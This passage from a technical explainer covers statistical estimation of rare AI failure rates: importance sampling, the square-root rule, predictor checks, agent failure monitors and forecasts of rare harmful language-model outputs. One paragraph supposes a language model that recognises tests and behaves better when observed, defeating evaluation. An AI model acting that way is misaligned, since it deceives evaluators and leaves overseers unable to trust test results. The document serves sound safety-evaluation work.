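$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}\,f_*(x) = \sum_x p_X(x)\,f_*(x) = p.$$

This holds for any $q$ that can pick every condition that might fail. The tester can therefore build $q$ from an inaccurate predictor without biasing the average. The predictor's errors do affect how widely the estimates scatter, and if it badly underestimates the chance of some failures, the estimate will usually be too low.

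In *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation methods, Owen (2018) cautions that although importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy, it can also give infinite variance. The result depends on the choice of sampling distribution $q$.

### The square-root rule

The best $q$ is the one that minimises the variance of the estimate. Since $c$ is 0 or 1, $c^2 = c$, and the variance is

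$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{P}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_x \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)} - p^2\right).$$

Only the sum depends on $q$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower limit for it, using the fact that the values of $q$ add up to 1:

$$\left(\sum_x p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}\right)^2 \le \sum_x \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)} \cdot \sum_x q(x) = \sum_x \frac{p_X(x)^2 f_*(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The two sides are equal when

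$$q(x) \propto p_X(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)}.$$

If two conditions are equally common and one fails 100 times as often as the other, the tester should test that one ten times as often. This is because the best plan tests equally common conditions in proportion to the standard deviation of their results, which is about $\sqrt{f}$ for a pass/fail result with a small failure probability $f$.

Many textbooks instead make $q$ proportional to $p_X(x)$ times the outcome itself. That rule is for simulators in which the same condition always has the same outcome. According to *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models* (Cao and Choe, 2018), statisticians have known it since the 1950s. In such a simulator $f_*$ is 0 or 1, so $\sqrt{f_*} = f_*$ and both rules give the same $q$. The ideal tester would then test only conditions that fail, each with a weight of exactly $p$, and the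 estimate would have no variance. The humanoid's falls depend partly on chance, so some variance always remains.

Chen and Choe (2017), in *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models*, derived the rule for random outcomes a year before the DeepMind group, in work that they applied to wind turbines. Their version also covers outcomes that are not binary. If $g$ is the loss from a test, such as the cost of a crash, the best choice is

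$$q(x) \propto p_X(x)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2 \mid x]}.$$

(Uesato and colleagues describe the case of non-binary outcomes as an open question, apparently unaware of this result.)

Chen and Choe estimate the expression under the root from a first batch of runs of the system itself, then use the remaining runs for the main estimate. This works when the system fails often enough in the first batch. For the humanoid, logs of weaker versions replace that batch.

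Sometimes setting up a new condition is expensive and repeating the same one is cheap. Cao and Choe give formulas for this case too. With $n$ runs in total, and writing $f$ for $f_*(x)$, the probability of picking a condition and the number of times to run it should be proportional to

$$p_X\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + f^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{n(1-f)}{1+(n-1)f}}.$$

With 1,000 runs, a condition that fails one time in a million gets about 11 times as many repeats as one that fails one time in ten, but the tester picks conditions that rarely fail much less often relative to how common they are. Multiplying the expressions for selection and repeats gives $p_X\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. For rare failures this is nearly the square-root rule, so the total effort per condition hardly changes.

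### A worked example

Suppose that one condition in 1,000 is hard and the system fails 10% of the time there. In all other conditions it fails once in a million tests. The failure rate is

$$p = 0.001 \times 0.1 + 0.999 \times 0.000001 \approx 0.000101,$$

and hard conditions account for 99% of it. The table compares four ways of choosing tests, assuming that the tester knows $f_*$ exactly.

| Choice of tests | Share spent on hard conditions | Weight of a failure in a hard condition | Weight of a failure elsewhere | Reduction in variance |
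|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | none |
| In proportion to $p_X\sqrt{f_*}$ | 24% | 0.0042 | 1.3 | 59 times |
| In proportion to $p_X f_*$ | 99% | 0.0010 | 101 | none |
| Half random, half in proportion to $p_X f_*$ | 50% | 0.0020 | 2.0 | 47 times |

With the square-root rule, the average of $\sqrt{f_*}$ is $0.001 \times 0.316 + 0.999 \times 0.001 = 0.001315$. Squaring this average and then subtracting $p^2$ gives a variance per test of 0.00000172. The variance per test for random testing is $p(1-p)$, or 0.000101, 59 times as large. After 10,000 tests, the standard error is 13% of the failure rate with the square-root rule and about 100% with random testing.

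Sampling in proportion to $p_X f_*$ has exactly the same variance as random testing, even though it focuses even more on dangerous conditions. The sum in the variance formula equals $p$ for both $q = p_X f_*/p$ and $q = p_X$. This holds whenever every condition has some chance of failing, however strongly failures cluster. The variance stays high because, with random outcomes, ordinary conditions have a small chance of failing instead of none, and the tester visits them so rarely that each failure there gets a very large weight.

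The variance is slightly misleading here because nearly all of it comes from an event that the tester will probably never see. Only 1% of the tests are run in ordinary conditions, and one in a million of those fails, so such a failure occurs about once in 100 million tests. Without one, the estimates stay close to 0.0001, which is only 1% too low. If one occurs in a batch of 10,000 tests, it counts as 101 failures and makes the estimate about 100 times too high. Most batches would give a good estimate, but the tester couldn't tell from the results that the missing failures make up 1% of the total and not 50%.

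Adding random tests, which statisticians call *defensive sampling*, fixes most of this, as the last row shows. It also limits the damage when the predictor is wrong, because no weight can exceed 2 if half the tests are random.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used defensive sampling to measure how often language models get simple arithmetic problems wrong. They give $p_X f_*$ as the best distribution, even though a model's answers to the same question vary. However, they count a failure only when the majority of $K$ answers is wrong or the vote is tied. A larger $K$ makes the outcome for each question more predictable, which brings the two rules closer together. On the problem where their method improved most on random testing, it needed almost as many tests as random testing at $K = 4$, 2.75 times fewer at $K = 8$ and 156 times fewer at $K = 16$. These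 figures are consistent with the theory, but voting also concentrates the failures on fewer questions, which may explain part of the gain.

### Drawing tests with the square-root rule

To use the rule, the tester replaces the unknown $f_*$ with the predictor $f$. Calculating $q$ for tens of millions of poses would be slow, but the tester only has to draw from it, and Uesato and colleagues do this by *rejection sampling*:

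1. Draw a condition from the test distribution.
2. Keep it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$. Otherwise, draw again.
3. Run the system from the condition. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$ to a running total.
4. After $T$ tests, divide the total by $T$ and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{f}$ over a large random sample of conditions.

Only the third step runs the system. In the worked example, the tester keeps about one condition in 760, so each test takes about 760 ratings. Of 10,000 tests, about 2,400 are in hard conditions, and 240 of those fail. Each failure adds $1/\sqrt{0.1} = 3.16$, for a total of about 760. Dividing this total by 10,000 and multiplying by 0.001315 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.0001.

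The procedure also works with $f^\alpha$ in place of $\sqrt{f}$, for an exponent $\alpha$ that the tester chooses. Uesato and colleagues suggest an exponent above one half if the predictor overestimates failure probabilities and below one half if it underestimates them. An error that multiplies every rating by the same factor cancels out, so adjusting the exponent can help only if the predictor exaggerates or understates the differences between conditions. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives random testing.

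### Results for the failure rate

Uesato and colleagues ran each estimator many times and counted how often the result missed the true rate by more than a factor of three. The table shows how many tests each estimator needed to keep such misses below 5% of runs.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Square-root rule with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Reduction | 14 times | 34 times |

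The humanoid's figure for random testing can be checked with the Poisson distribution. At a rate of one fall per 110,000 tests, 510,000 tests produce an average of 4.6 falls. The estimate is too low by more than a factor of three if the robot falls once or not at all, which has a probability of 5.6%, very close to the target.

These reductions are much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold reductions for failure search. Finding one fall of the humanoid took 33 guided tests, and estimating its failure rate took about 450 times as many. A search can start with the most dangerous poses, while the estimate must also include falls from moderately dangerous ones. At 2.5 seconds per episode, going from 510,000 episodes to 15,000 still cuts the testing time from 15 days to about ten hours, plus the time to rate the poses.

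A factor of three is a wide margin. If the true rate is 1 in 110,000, any estimate between 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 37,000 falls within it. Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison with narrower and wider margins, and the predictor still did better.

### Choosing the most reliable of 50 versions

A developer choosing which version of a system to release only needs to compare the versions' failure rates. Uesato and colleagues looked for the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at even intervals after the early part of training.

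Random testing could hardly distinguish the 50 versions of the robot. After 500,000 episodes, more than were used to train the robot, 36 versions had never fallen, and the developer would have had to pick one of them at random. An even split gives each version only 10,000 episodes, and a humanoid of median reliability will usually complete that many without falling.

The 36 clean records were misleading. Uesato and colleagues later ran 160,000 random tests on every version to measure the real failure rates, and only two versions never fell. The tests took 231 days of processor time.

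The estimator that used the predictor soon found falls in the weak versions and ruled them out. The version it selected was more than three times as reliable as the average version chosen by random testing. This figure is conservative because it treats the two versions that never fell in the longer check as if they had fallen once in 160,000 tests.

The humanoid did not become steadily more reliable during training. Uesato and colleagues suggest that falls had become too rare for training to reduce them further. They found that choosing a version with the predictor worked better than taking the last version or picking one of the last few at random.

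### Later sampling methods

The 2018 estimator selects only the initial condition of each test. A tester who also controls disturbances during the run has many more values to choose. A test with 200 time steps and six disturbances per step involves 1,200 numbers, and fitting one distribution to all of them is extremely difficult.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, break this choice into single steps. Their method, SPAIS, trains a neural network that looks at the system's current state and gives a normal distribution from which to draw the next disturbance. If $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the real probability density of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$, and $q(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the network's, the weight of a whole run is

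$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

SPAIS keeps a population of runs and uses the network to generate new ones each round. A new run can replace an old one, with a probability that depends on how likely each run is in reality and how close it came to failing. The network then trains on the updated population. To measure closeness, SPAIS replaces the pass/fail outcome with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 as a score approaches and passes the failure threshold. SPAIS therefore needs a dense signal, unlike the 2018 method.

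Delecki and colleagues tested SPAIS on four simulated systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate. The last three columns show the average error over ten estimates, as a percentage of the true rate.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random testing | Cross-entropy method | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum kept upright by a controller | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
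| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| Ground-collision avoidance for an F-16 | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

At these rates, 50,000 random runs contain between one and three failures on average, which explains the large errors in the third column. The cross-entropy method erred on the pendulum because it pushed in only one direction. The pendulum can fall to either side, so the method counted only about half of the failures.

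The "true" failure rates are estimates from 10 million random runs. For the pendulum, about 200 of those runs fail, so the reference rate has a standard error of 7%, slightly larger than the 6% error measured for SPAIS. SPAIS's advantage over the cross-entropy method was smallest for aircraft collision avoidance, where both methods' errors also varied widely between trials.

Learned sampling has since been used to study rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of more than 800 times over random testing for certain language-model outputs with probabilities below one in 10 million. Its method also uses a dense signal.

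*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two learned methods on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulated test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's reading of that vehicle's position. Random testing caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. The first learned method was adaptive stress testing, and the second was a diffusion model trained to produce noise like that in the 30% of runs that came closest to a collision. Both methods scored each run by the smallest distance between the vehicles.

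After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs and the diffusion model in about 3%, so adaptive stress testing is clearly better for finding failures. But it tended to repeat one collision pattern, using noise that would rarely occur. The diffusion model's nine collisions were more varied and came from noise about as likely as the noise in the random tests, which makes it the more promising starting point for estimating risk.

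Neither percentage is the truck's own failure rate. Warner and colleagues also set the noise at the highest level that a safety specification would allow, instead of measuring a real sensor. Even with the correct weights, an estimate from these tests would describe a truck whose sensors barely meet the specification.

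## Checking whether the predictor can be trusted

Importance sampling corrects for the tester's choice of tests, but it can't count failures that never turn up. If the predictor rates a dangerous condition as safe, the tester will seldom test it. The continuation approach assumes, as Uesato and colleagues state, that weaker versions of a system fail in ways related to the failures of the final one. How often the predictor misses a dangerous condition depends on how well that assumption holds.

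### Do weaker versions fail in the same places?

The failures of the weaker and final controllers should overlap somewhat, because a pose that throws the robot's weight far to one side is hard for any controller. The 2018 search also supports this assumption. Using a predictor trained on weaker humanoids, it found falls of the final one in about 3,100 times fewer tests than random testing, which would have been impossible if the two sets of falls had nothing in common.

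Xu and colleagues provide a more direct test. They reran conditions from three logs on the finished agents: the parking log, one for a humanoid that has to stay upright for 300 steps, and one for a car that steers by camera. The shares below follow from the outcomes that changed and the overall failure rates.

| Agent | Conditions that failed in training: share that failed again | Conditions that passed in training: share that now failed |
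|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

For all three agents, conditions that had caused a failure during training were at least nine times as likely to cause one now as conditions that had not.

The last column may include failures that only the finished agent has, but chance could also explain many of them. For the humanoid, the column covers 406 falls, more than half of the total. Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a robot that falls from some pose one time in three will often pass one run and fail the next. If the two runs differed only by chance, about as many outcomes would change in each direction. The humanoid's results roughly fit this pattern, with 439 failures becoming passes and 406 passes becoming failures.

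The evidence for new failures is stronger for the driving agent. It failed in 291 conditions that it had passed in training and passed in 227 that it had failed in training. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The agent's failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%.

In both cases the finished agent failed about as often as the agent in the log, so these results provide little evidence about transfer from a much weaker version of the agent, which the 2018 method relies on.

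*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) analysed language-model agents running on two models, each of which had attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. The two models' success rates per task had a correlation of 0.863. Tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail could account for most of that correlation, so it doesn't show whether the models' rare failures occur on the same tasks.

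There are also reasons to doubt the assumption. Training has the most chances to remove the failures that weaker versions show most often, so the failures that remain may be mostly ones it seldom triggered. A stronger system can also fail in new ways because it can do things its predecessors couldn't. For example, a car that has learned to take bends faster can skid where a slower version wouldn't.

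More training does not always make a system more reliable. The 2018 humanoid did not improve steadily, and Biagiola and Tonella report that their humanoid's performance dropped after the first phase of training. Such a drop could come from new weaknesses or the return of old ones.

A language model that is capable enough to recognise a test, and behaves better when it does, would be a particularly hard case. Weaker versions that can't recognise tests would behave the same way in tests and in use, so their records would contain no examples of the difference. Random testing would not help, because the model could recognise random tests too. The test distribution would no longer represent ordinary use, and no predictor can correct for that.

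### A predictor that misses half of the failures

A small example shows how a blind spot affects a risk estimate. Regions A and B each make up 0.1% of the test distribution. The system fails 10% of the time in both and never fails elsewhere, so the true failure rate is 0.0002. The predictor correctly gives A a failure probability of 0.1, but gives everything else, including B, a probability of one in a million. The tester runs 1,000 tests using the square-root rule.

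| | Predictor's rating | Expected tests | Expected failures | What one failure adds to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 240 | 24 | 0.000004 |
| B | 0.000001 | 0.76 | 0.076 | 0.0013 |
| Everything else | 0.000001 | 759 | 0 | (never fails) |

The chance of seeing no failure in B is $e^{-0.076}$, or about 93%. In that case the estimate is close to 0.0001, half the true rate. If one failure in B occurs, the estimate is about 0.0014, seven times the true rate.

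The estimator is still unbiased. Over many repetitions of the whole experiment, the few estimates that are far too high balance the many that are too low, and the average is 0.0002. But a tester normally runs the experiment once, and will probably get one of the low estimates.

The tester cannot detect this problem from the usual error bars. The standard error calculated from the 24 failures in A is about 0.00002, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.00006 to 0.00014, and this interval excludes the true rate. The real standard error is about 18 times as large, but nearly all of it comes from failures in B, which the tester has not seen.

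Random testing would probably miss B as well, since 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of containing no failure there. But it would usually miss A too. A tester who saw no failures would know only that the failure rate is below about 0.003, and would be less likely to mistake the result for a precise measurement.

Lower ratings make the problem worse. If the predictor rated everything outside A at one in a trillion, the estimate would miss B 99.97% of the time, and finding one failure in B would make the estimate about 1,600 times too high. The 2018 humanoid's predictor reduces this danger by rating unfamiliar poses near one half, but this doesn't help if B consists of poses that weaker robots handled safely.

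Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method will often underestimate the risk when the number of tests is limited. Using the predictor to choose between versions of a system makes this problem worse. Suppose a second version has the same failure rate of 0.0002 but fails only in B. Its estimated failure rate will usually be zero, so the developer will release it instead of the first version because the predictor misses its failures.

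A failure search with poor coverage keeps finding the same failures. Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines known failures, to find tracks with a high predicted risk for the driving agent. On average, 36.8 of the 50 proposed tracks caused a failure, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures in the training log, leaving only 3.8 new ones. Picking the highest-rated of 3,000 new tracks gave 12.2 new failures. They suggest that their predictor was accurate enough to keep the genetic search in one dangerous region, while less accurate predictors let it drift away and find others.

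Testers can measure the diversity of failures by grouping similar ones and counting the groups. Using a measure of this kind, Biagiola and Tonella found that the failures from their search were 78% more diverse on average than those from the 2018 sampling method. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) extends their tool to search for conditions that differ from one another, as well as for high predicted risk.

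### Predicting a later version from earlier ones

The first check needs no new runs. The tester trains the predictor on the early part of the log, uses it to rate the initial conditions of later episodes, and compares the ratings with what happened. If a later version often falls from poses that the predictor rated as very safe, the assumption that versions fail in similar conditions has already been wrong once.

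The split has to follow time. Biagiola and Tonella checked their classifiers on a random tenth of the log, so the training data included episodes from the same stages as the test data. Even then, the classifiers missed many failures:

| Agent | Flagged conditions that had failed (precision) | Failures that the classifier flagged (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 24% | 17% |
| Humanoid | 62% | 48% |
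| Driving | 25% | 12% |

They chose the classifiers for precision and required only 10% recall, which is sensible for a search that needs some failures quickly. Missed failures matter more when estimating risk, so a tester should check how low the predictor rated them. A dangerous condition rated at 1% will still get plenty of tests, but one rated at one in a million will not.

The tester should also score the predictor on each version separately. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher rating than a randomly chosen pass. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Suppose the log contains equal numbers of episodes from a version that fails 10% of the time and one that fails 1% of the time. A predictor that rates episodes only by version has an AUROC of 0.72, even though it can't distinguish dangerous poses from safe ones. The 2018 predictor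 receives the training stage and the noise level as inputs, so a score pooled over the whole log could overstate its ability to identify dangerous poses in the same way.

The predictor should get a separate score on new kinds of situation. When Xu and colleagues tested an ordinary neural-network classifier on parking slots missing from its training data, its AUROC was 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

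This check needs failures in the later version, and the final version has almost none. A developer might train the predictor on a stage at which the humanoid falls once in 1,000 episodes, then check its predictions on a stage at which the humanoid falls once in 10,000, where 200,000 episodes contain about 20 falls. Applying the result to the final version, which falls once in 110,000 episodes, would still be an extrapolation.

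### Random tests alongside the guided ones

Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones. If the tester alternates between the two, the total number of tests is at most twice what the faster method would need alone. Random tests also reach every condition as often as it occurs, however the predictor rates it.

With equal numbers of random and guided tests, this check protects only against very large errors. The guided method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the median humanoid's failure rate. If that estimate is right, 15,000 random episodes would produce 0.14 falls on average. A random run without falls shows only that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, which is 22 times the estimate. If the true rate were ten times the estimate, the random run would contain at least one fall about 74% of the time. But a single fall would not prove the estimate wrong, since at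 least one would occur 13% of the time even if the estimate were right.

Detecting a predictor that misses half the risk takes far more episodes. In 1.1 million random episodes, the tester expects 10 falls if the estimate is right and 20 if the true rate is twice as high. A tester who rejects the estimate after 16 or more falls has about a 5% chance of rejecting a correct estimate and about an 84% chance of catching a twofold error. Running that many episodes takes a month of simulation for the humanoid, so a developer might do it once before a release but not for every new version.

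### The largest weights

In the example with regions A and B, the 93% of experiments that miss B show no sign of a problem. Each of the 24 or so failures adds the same small amount to the estimate. The tester should therefore also calculate how much a failure would have added if one had occurred among the low-rated tests. In this example it would have added 0.0013, which is 13 times the whole estimate, so the result depends heavily on the absence of such failures.

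About 760 of the 1,000 tests were in low-rated conditions, and none failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate in those conditions is below 3/760, or about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. Those conditions make up nearly the whole test distribution, so the overall failure rate could also be as high as about 0.4%, which is 40 times the estimate.

A failure with a very large weight can look like an outlier. In the example, one failure in B accounts for 93% of the estimate, and a tester who deletes it returns to the figure that is half the true rate. A better response is to run more tests around the condition that produced the failure, retrain the predictor on the results, and repeat the estimate with fresh tests.

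### A simple score for comparison

The last check compares the predictor with a much simpler score, such as the sharpness of the tightest bend on a track or how far a pose leans from upright. If the simple score ranks failures equally well, the predictor adds no benefit and takes time to train.

Xu and colleagues compared failure predictors on the humanoid by their precision averaged over all possible thresholds. A random ranking would score 0.066. DreamTest, their world model, scored 0.198, and an ordinary neural network scored 0.149. A polynomial function of the starting pose scored 0.177, which was not significantly different from DreamTest. DreamTest had a clear advantage on the parking and driving tasks, where the outcome depends more on what happens during the episode.

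A simple score is also useful where its ratings differ from the predictor's. Suppose the 1% of conditions that a simple score rates as most dangerous includes all of region B. One in ten of those conditions is then in B, and one in ten conditions in B fails, so about 300 tests give a 95% chance of finding a failure there. Random testing would need about 30,000 tests for the same chance. The tester can run a few hundred tests on conditions that the simple score rates as dangerous and the predictor rates as safe, without having to trust the simple score.

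### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor that does well in all of these checks may still be useless for deciding, during a run, whether that run is about to fail. Developers want monitors that can do this for language-model agents, because stopping a doomed run early saves time and money. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues show that the usual way of scoring such monitors can hide the fact that a monitor cannot do this at all.

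In their example, an agent solved one coding task nine times out of ten and another only once in ten attempts. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure, and every run of the second a 90% risk, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though it uses no information from the individual runs. Among runs of the same task, all the ratings are equal, so its AUROC is 0.5.

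The same thing happened in a collection of 80,036 coding runs. A score based only on how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but again only 0.5 within a task. A predictor that used the first five turns of each run had an AUROC of 0.69 overall and 0.54 within a task. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the overall AUROC were between different tasks or different models, so how well a predictor does within a task barely affects it.

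Other early monitors did no better, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55 within a task. In replays of recorded runs under a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. Knowing task difficulty helped much more. One agent solved 162 tasks with 2 million tokens when it chose which tasks to attempt, compared with 53 when it took them in turn.

Some published scores were also too high because the predictions were timed using each run's total length, which isn't known until the run ends. A monitor that predicted a quarter of the way through each run had an AUROC of 0.630. When it predicted after a fixed number of turns, at a similar point, its AUROC was 0.566.

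Failing runs also seem harder to recognise in stronger agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC within a task fell as capability rose, from 0.83 for the weakest model to 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues treat this as only an association because the models also differ in other ways.

The 2018 predictor takes only the initial condition as input, so it gives every run from the same pose the same rating. That is enough for choosing tests, where the tester wants to know which poses are hard, but not for stopping a working robot before it falls. Even a perfect predictor with this input could only give the probability of a fall from each pose. If the robot falls from a bad pose one time in ten, a monitor that stopped every run from that pose would interrupt nine harmless runs for every fall it prevented.

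### Weaknesses in the 2018 evidence

Uesato and colleagues tested two kinds of simulated agent and chose the settings that determined how rare failures were and how much information about them the log contained. If a developer's training process has nothing like the car's harder tracks or the humanoid's noisy copies, the predictor will probably be weaker.

They also defined failure by hand, with simple rules that a simulator can check without error. Falls are so rare that if an automatic check wrongly reported one in every 10,000 safe episodes, random testing would produce about 11 false reports for every real fall.

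The choice of competing methods is more open to criticism. Uesato and colleagues argued against the cross-entropy method and subset simulation but did not run them, even though head height was an obvious candidate for a dense signal. At 10% per level, subset simulation would take just over five levels to reach a failure rate of one in 110,000. With 1,000 runs per level, that is a little over 5,000 runs, compared with the 15,000 guided tests that the predictor needed. If head height had worked well as a score, the older method might have outperformed the predictor.

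Their defence is that they study testers who receive only a pass or a fail. Both older methods also face practical obstacles, though the argument doesn't depend on them. Both use the probability of a slightly altered test case, but the humanoid's test distribution is a collection of recorded poses, with no formula for that probability. The hidden randomness in the robot's falls is a further problem for subset simulation. The missing formula is less of a problem for the car, whose tracks consist of 12 numbers.

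It is unclear from later work whether a dense signal would have helped. Delecki and colleagues' method, SPAIS, used one successfully on other simulated systems that failed almost as rarely as the humanoid. Biagiola and Tonella trained their humanoid's predictor on how close the humanoid's abdomen came to the limits that define a fall, because training had produced too few failures for a classifier. But when Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches, a predictor trained on a continuous measure of severity ranked failures less well than a pass/fail classifier on all three tasks. The logs they used contained between 132 and 836 failures, so the classifier had plenty of examples to learn from.

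Uesato and colleagues also claim that their predictor covers the failures well. The risk estimates are the main evidence, since a predictor that missed a large share of the failures would usually give estimates below the reference rate from random testing. However, their main criterion accepts any estimate within a factor of three, so a predictor that always missed half of the falls could meet it with estimates around half the true rate. The repeats with narrower margins are stricter, but they still concern agents whose failure rates the group had already measured with millions of random tests, and a developer who needs the method will not have those measurements.

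Xu and colleagues tested a method similar to the 2018 search. They used a neural network trained on the log to rate 3,000 random conditions, then ran the top 50. For the parking agent this produced 2 new failures on average, compared with 0.5 from random testing, and for the humanoid 11.6, compared with at most 4. These gains are far smaller than in 2018, partly because running the top 50 of 3,000 is less selective than running the top one of 10,000. There was also less room for improvement, since even a perfect search could beat random testing only by a factor of 15 for a humanoid that falls in 6.6% of episodes. Both agents fail more than a thousand times as often as the 2018 humanoid, so these experiments can neither confirm nor refute the 3,100-fold gain.

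## Finding rare behaviours in language models

For a language model, the initial condition is the prompt, and a failure is any answer the developer wants to prevent, such as one that encourages a user to harm themselves. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while the largest services answer billions a day. If a failure appears once in 100 million prompts, a safety test will almost certainly miss it, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day will produce it about ten times in that day.

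Searching for such answers is difficult because prompts are discrete. The signed-gradient attack, which changes every pixel by a tiny amount, has no equivalent for words. A tester can only swap one word for another, which may change the answer completely or not at all.

The outcome is usually binary as well. A *judge*, most often another language model, labels each answer as showing the behaviour or not.

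Developers often automate the search by using reinforcement learning to train a model to write the prompts, with the judge's verdict as the reward. If the behaviour is rare enough, whole batches of prompts get no reward, so training can't favour any prompt over the others. The cross-entropy method breaks down on pass/fail results for the same reason.

With a language model, unlike the humanoid robot, a tester who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of an answer that never appears in any test. To write an answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of five tokens with a probability of 1% each has a probability of one in 10 billion. These probabilities give the tester a dense signal even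 when the judge returns only zeros.

### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test. Its basic quantity is the *elicitation probability* of a prompt, the chance that one answer to that prompt shows the behaviour. A failure predictor tries to estimate the same quantity, $f_*(x)$.

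A tester can estimate the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. This includes harmful answers however they are worded, but 100 samples can't distinguish a probability of one in 1,000 from one in a billion. The tester can instead write out one harmful answer and calculate the probability that the model produces it. This works for tiny probabilities and takes a single pass through the model, but it misses other ways of giving the same harmful information. Jones and colleagues mostly used the second method because it takes much less computation.

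They forecast three quantities for a deployment with $n$ prompts:

- The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ prompts.
- The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each prompt once, $1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $i$.

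The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### Forecasting the worst prompts

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. A test with 1,000 prompts gives rough estimates of $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$. To forecast a deployment with 100,000 prompts, the tester needs $Q(100{,}000)$, but the test probably contains no prompt with an elicitation probability that high.

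Jones and colleagues assume that the logarithm of $Q$ follows a power law:

$$-\log_{10} Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that the tester fits to the most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose the top 1% of prompts reach an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% reach $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its former size. Under the power law, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts.

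| Share of prompts | $n$ | $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 100 | 6 | 0.000001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 |

In this example $C$ is 13.5 and $k$ is 0.176. The most dangerous of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 answers, even if no prompt in the test produced it.

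The forecasts depend heavily on the choice of curve. If the exponent instead fell by 2 at every step, the same two measurements would give forecasts of 0.01 and 1, where 1 means that the most dangerous prompt would fail every time.

The argument for the power law comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel distribution, describes the quantity $-\log(-\log p)$, and the power law follows from its tail. They chose the Gumbel distribution by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main support for this assumption is the accuracy of the forecasts.

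In practice they fit the curve to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test instead of to two points. This reduces the noise, but the forecast still depends on only ten prompts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base models.

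The power-law forecast was off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to the values of $-\log(-\log p)$ for all the prompts in the test, was off by an average of 2.4 powers of ten, or a factor of about 250. The power-law forecast's typical error fell from a factor of about 100 in tests with 100 prompts to about 20 in tests with 1,000.

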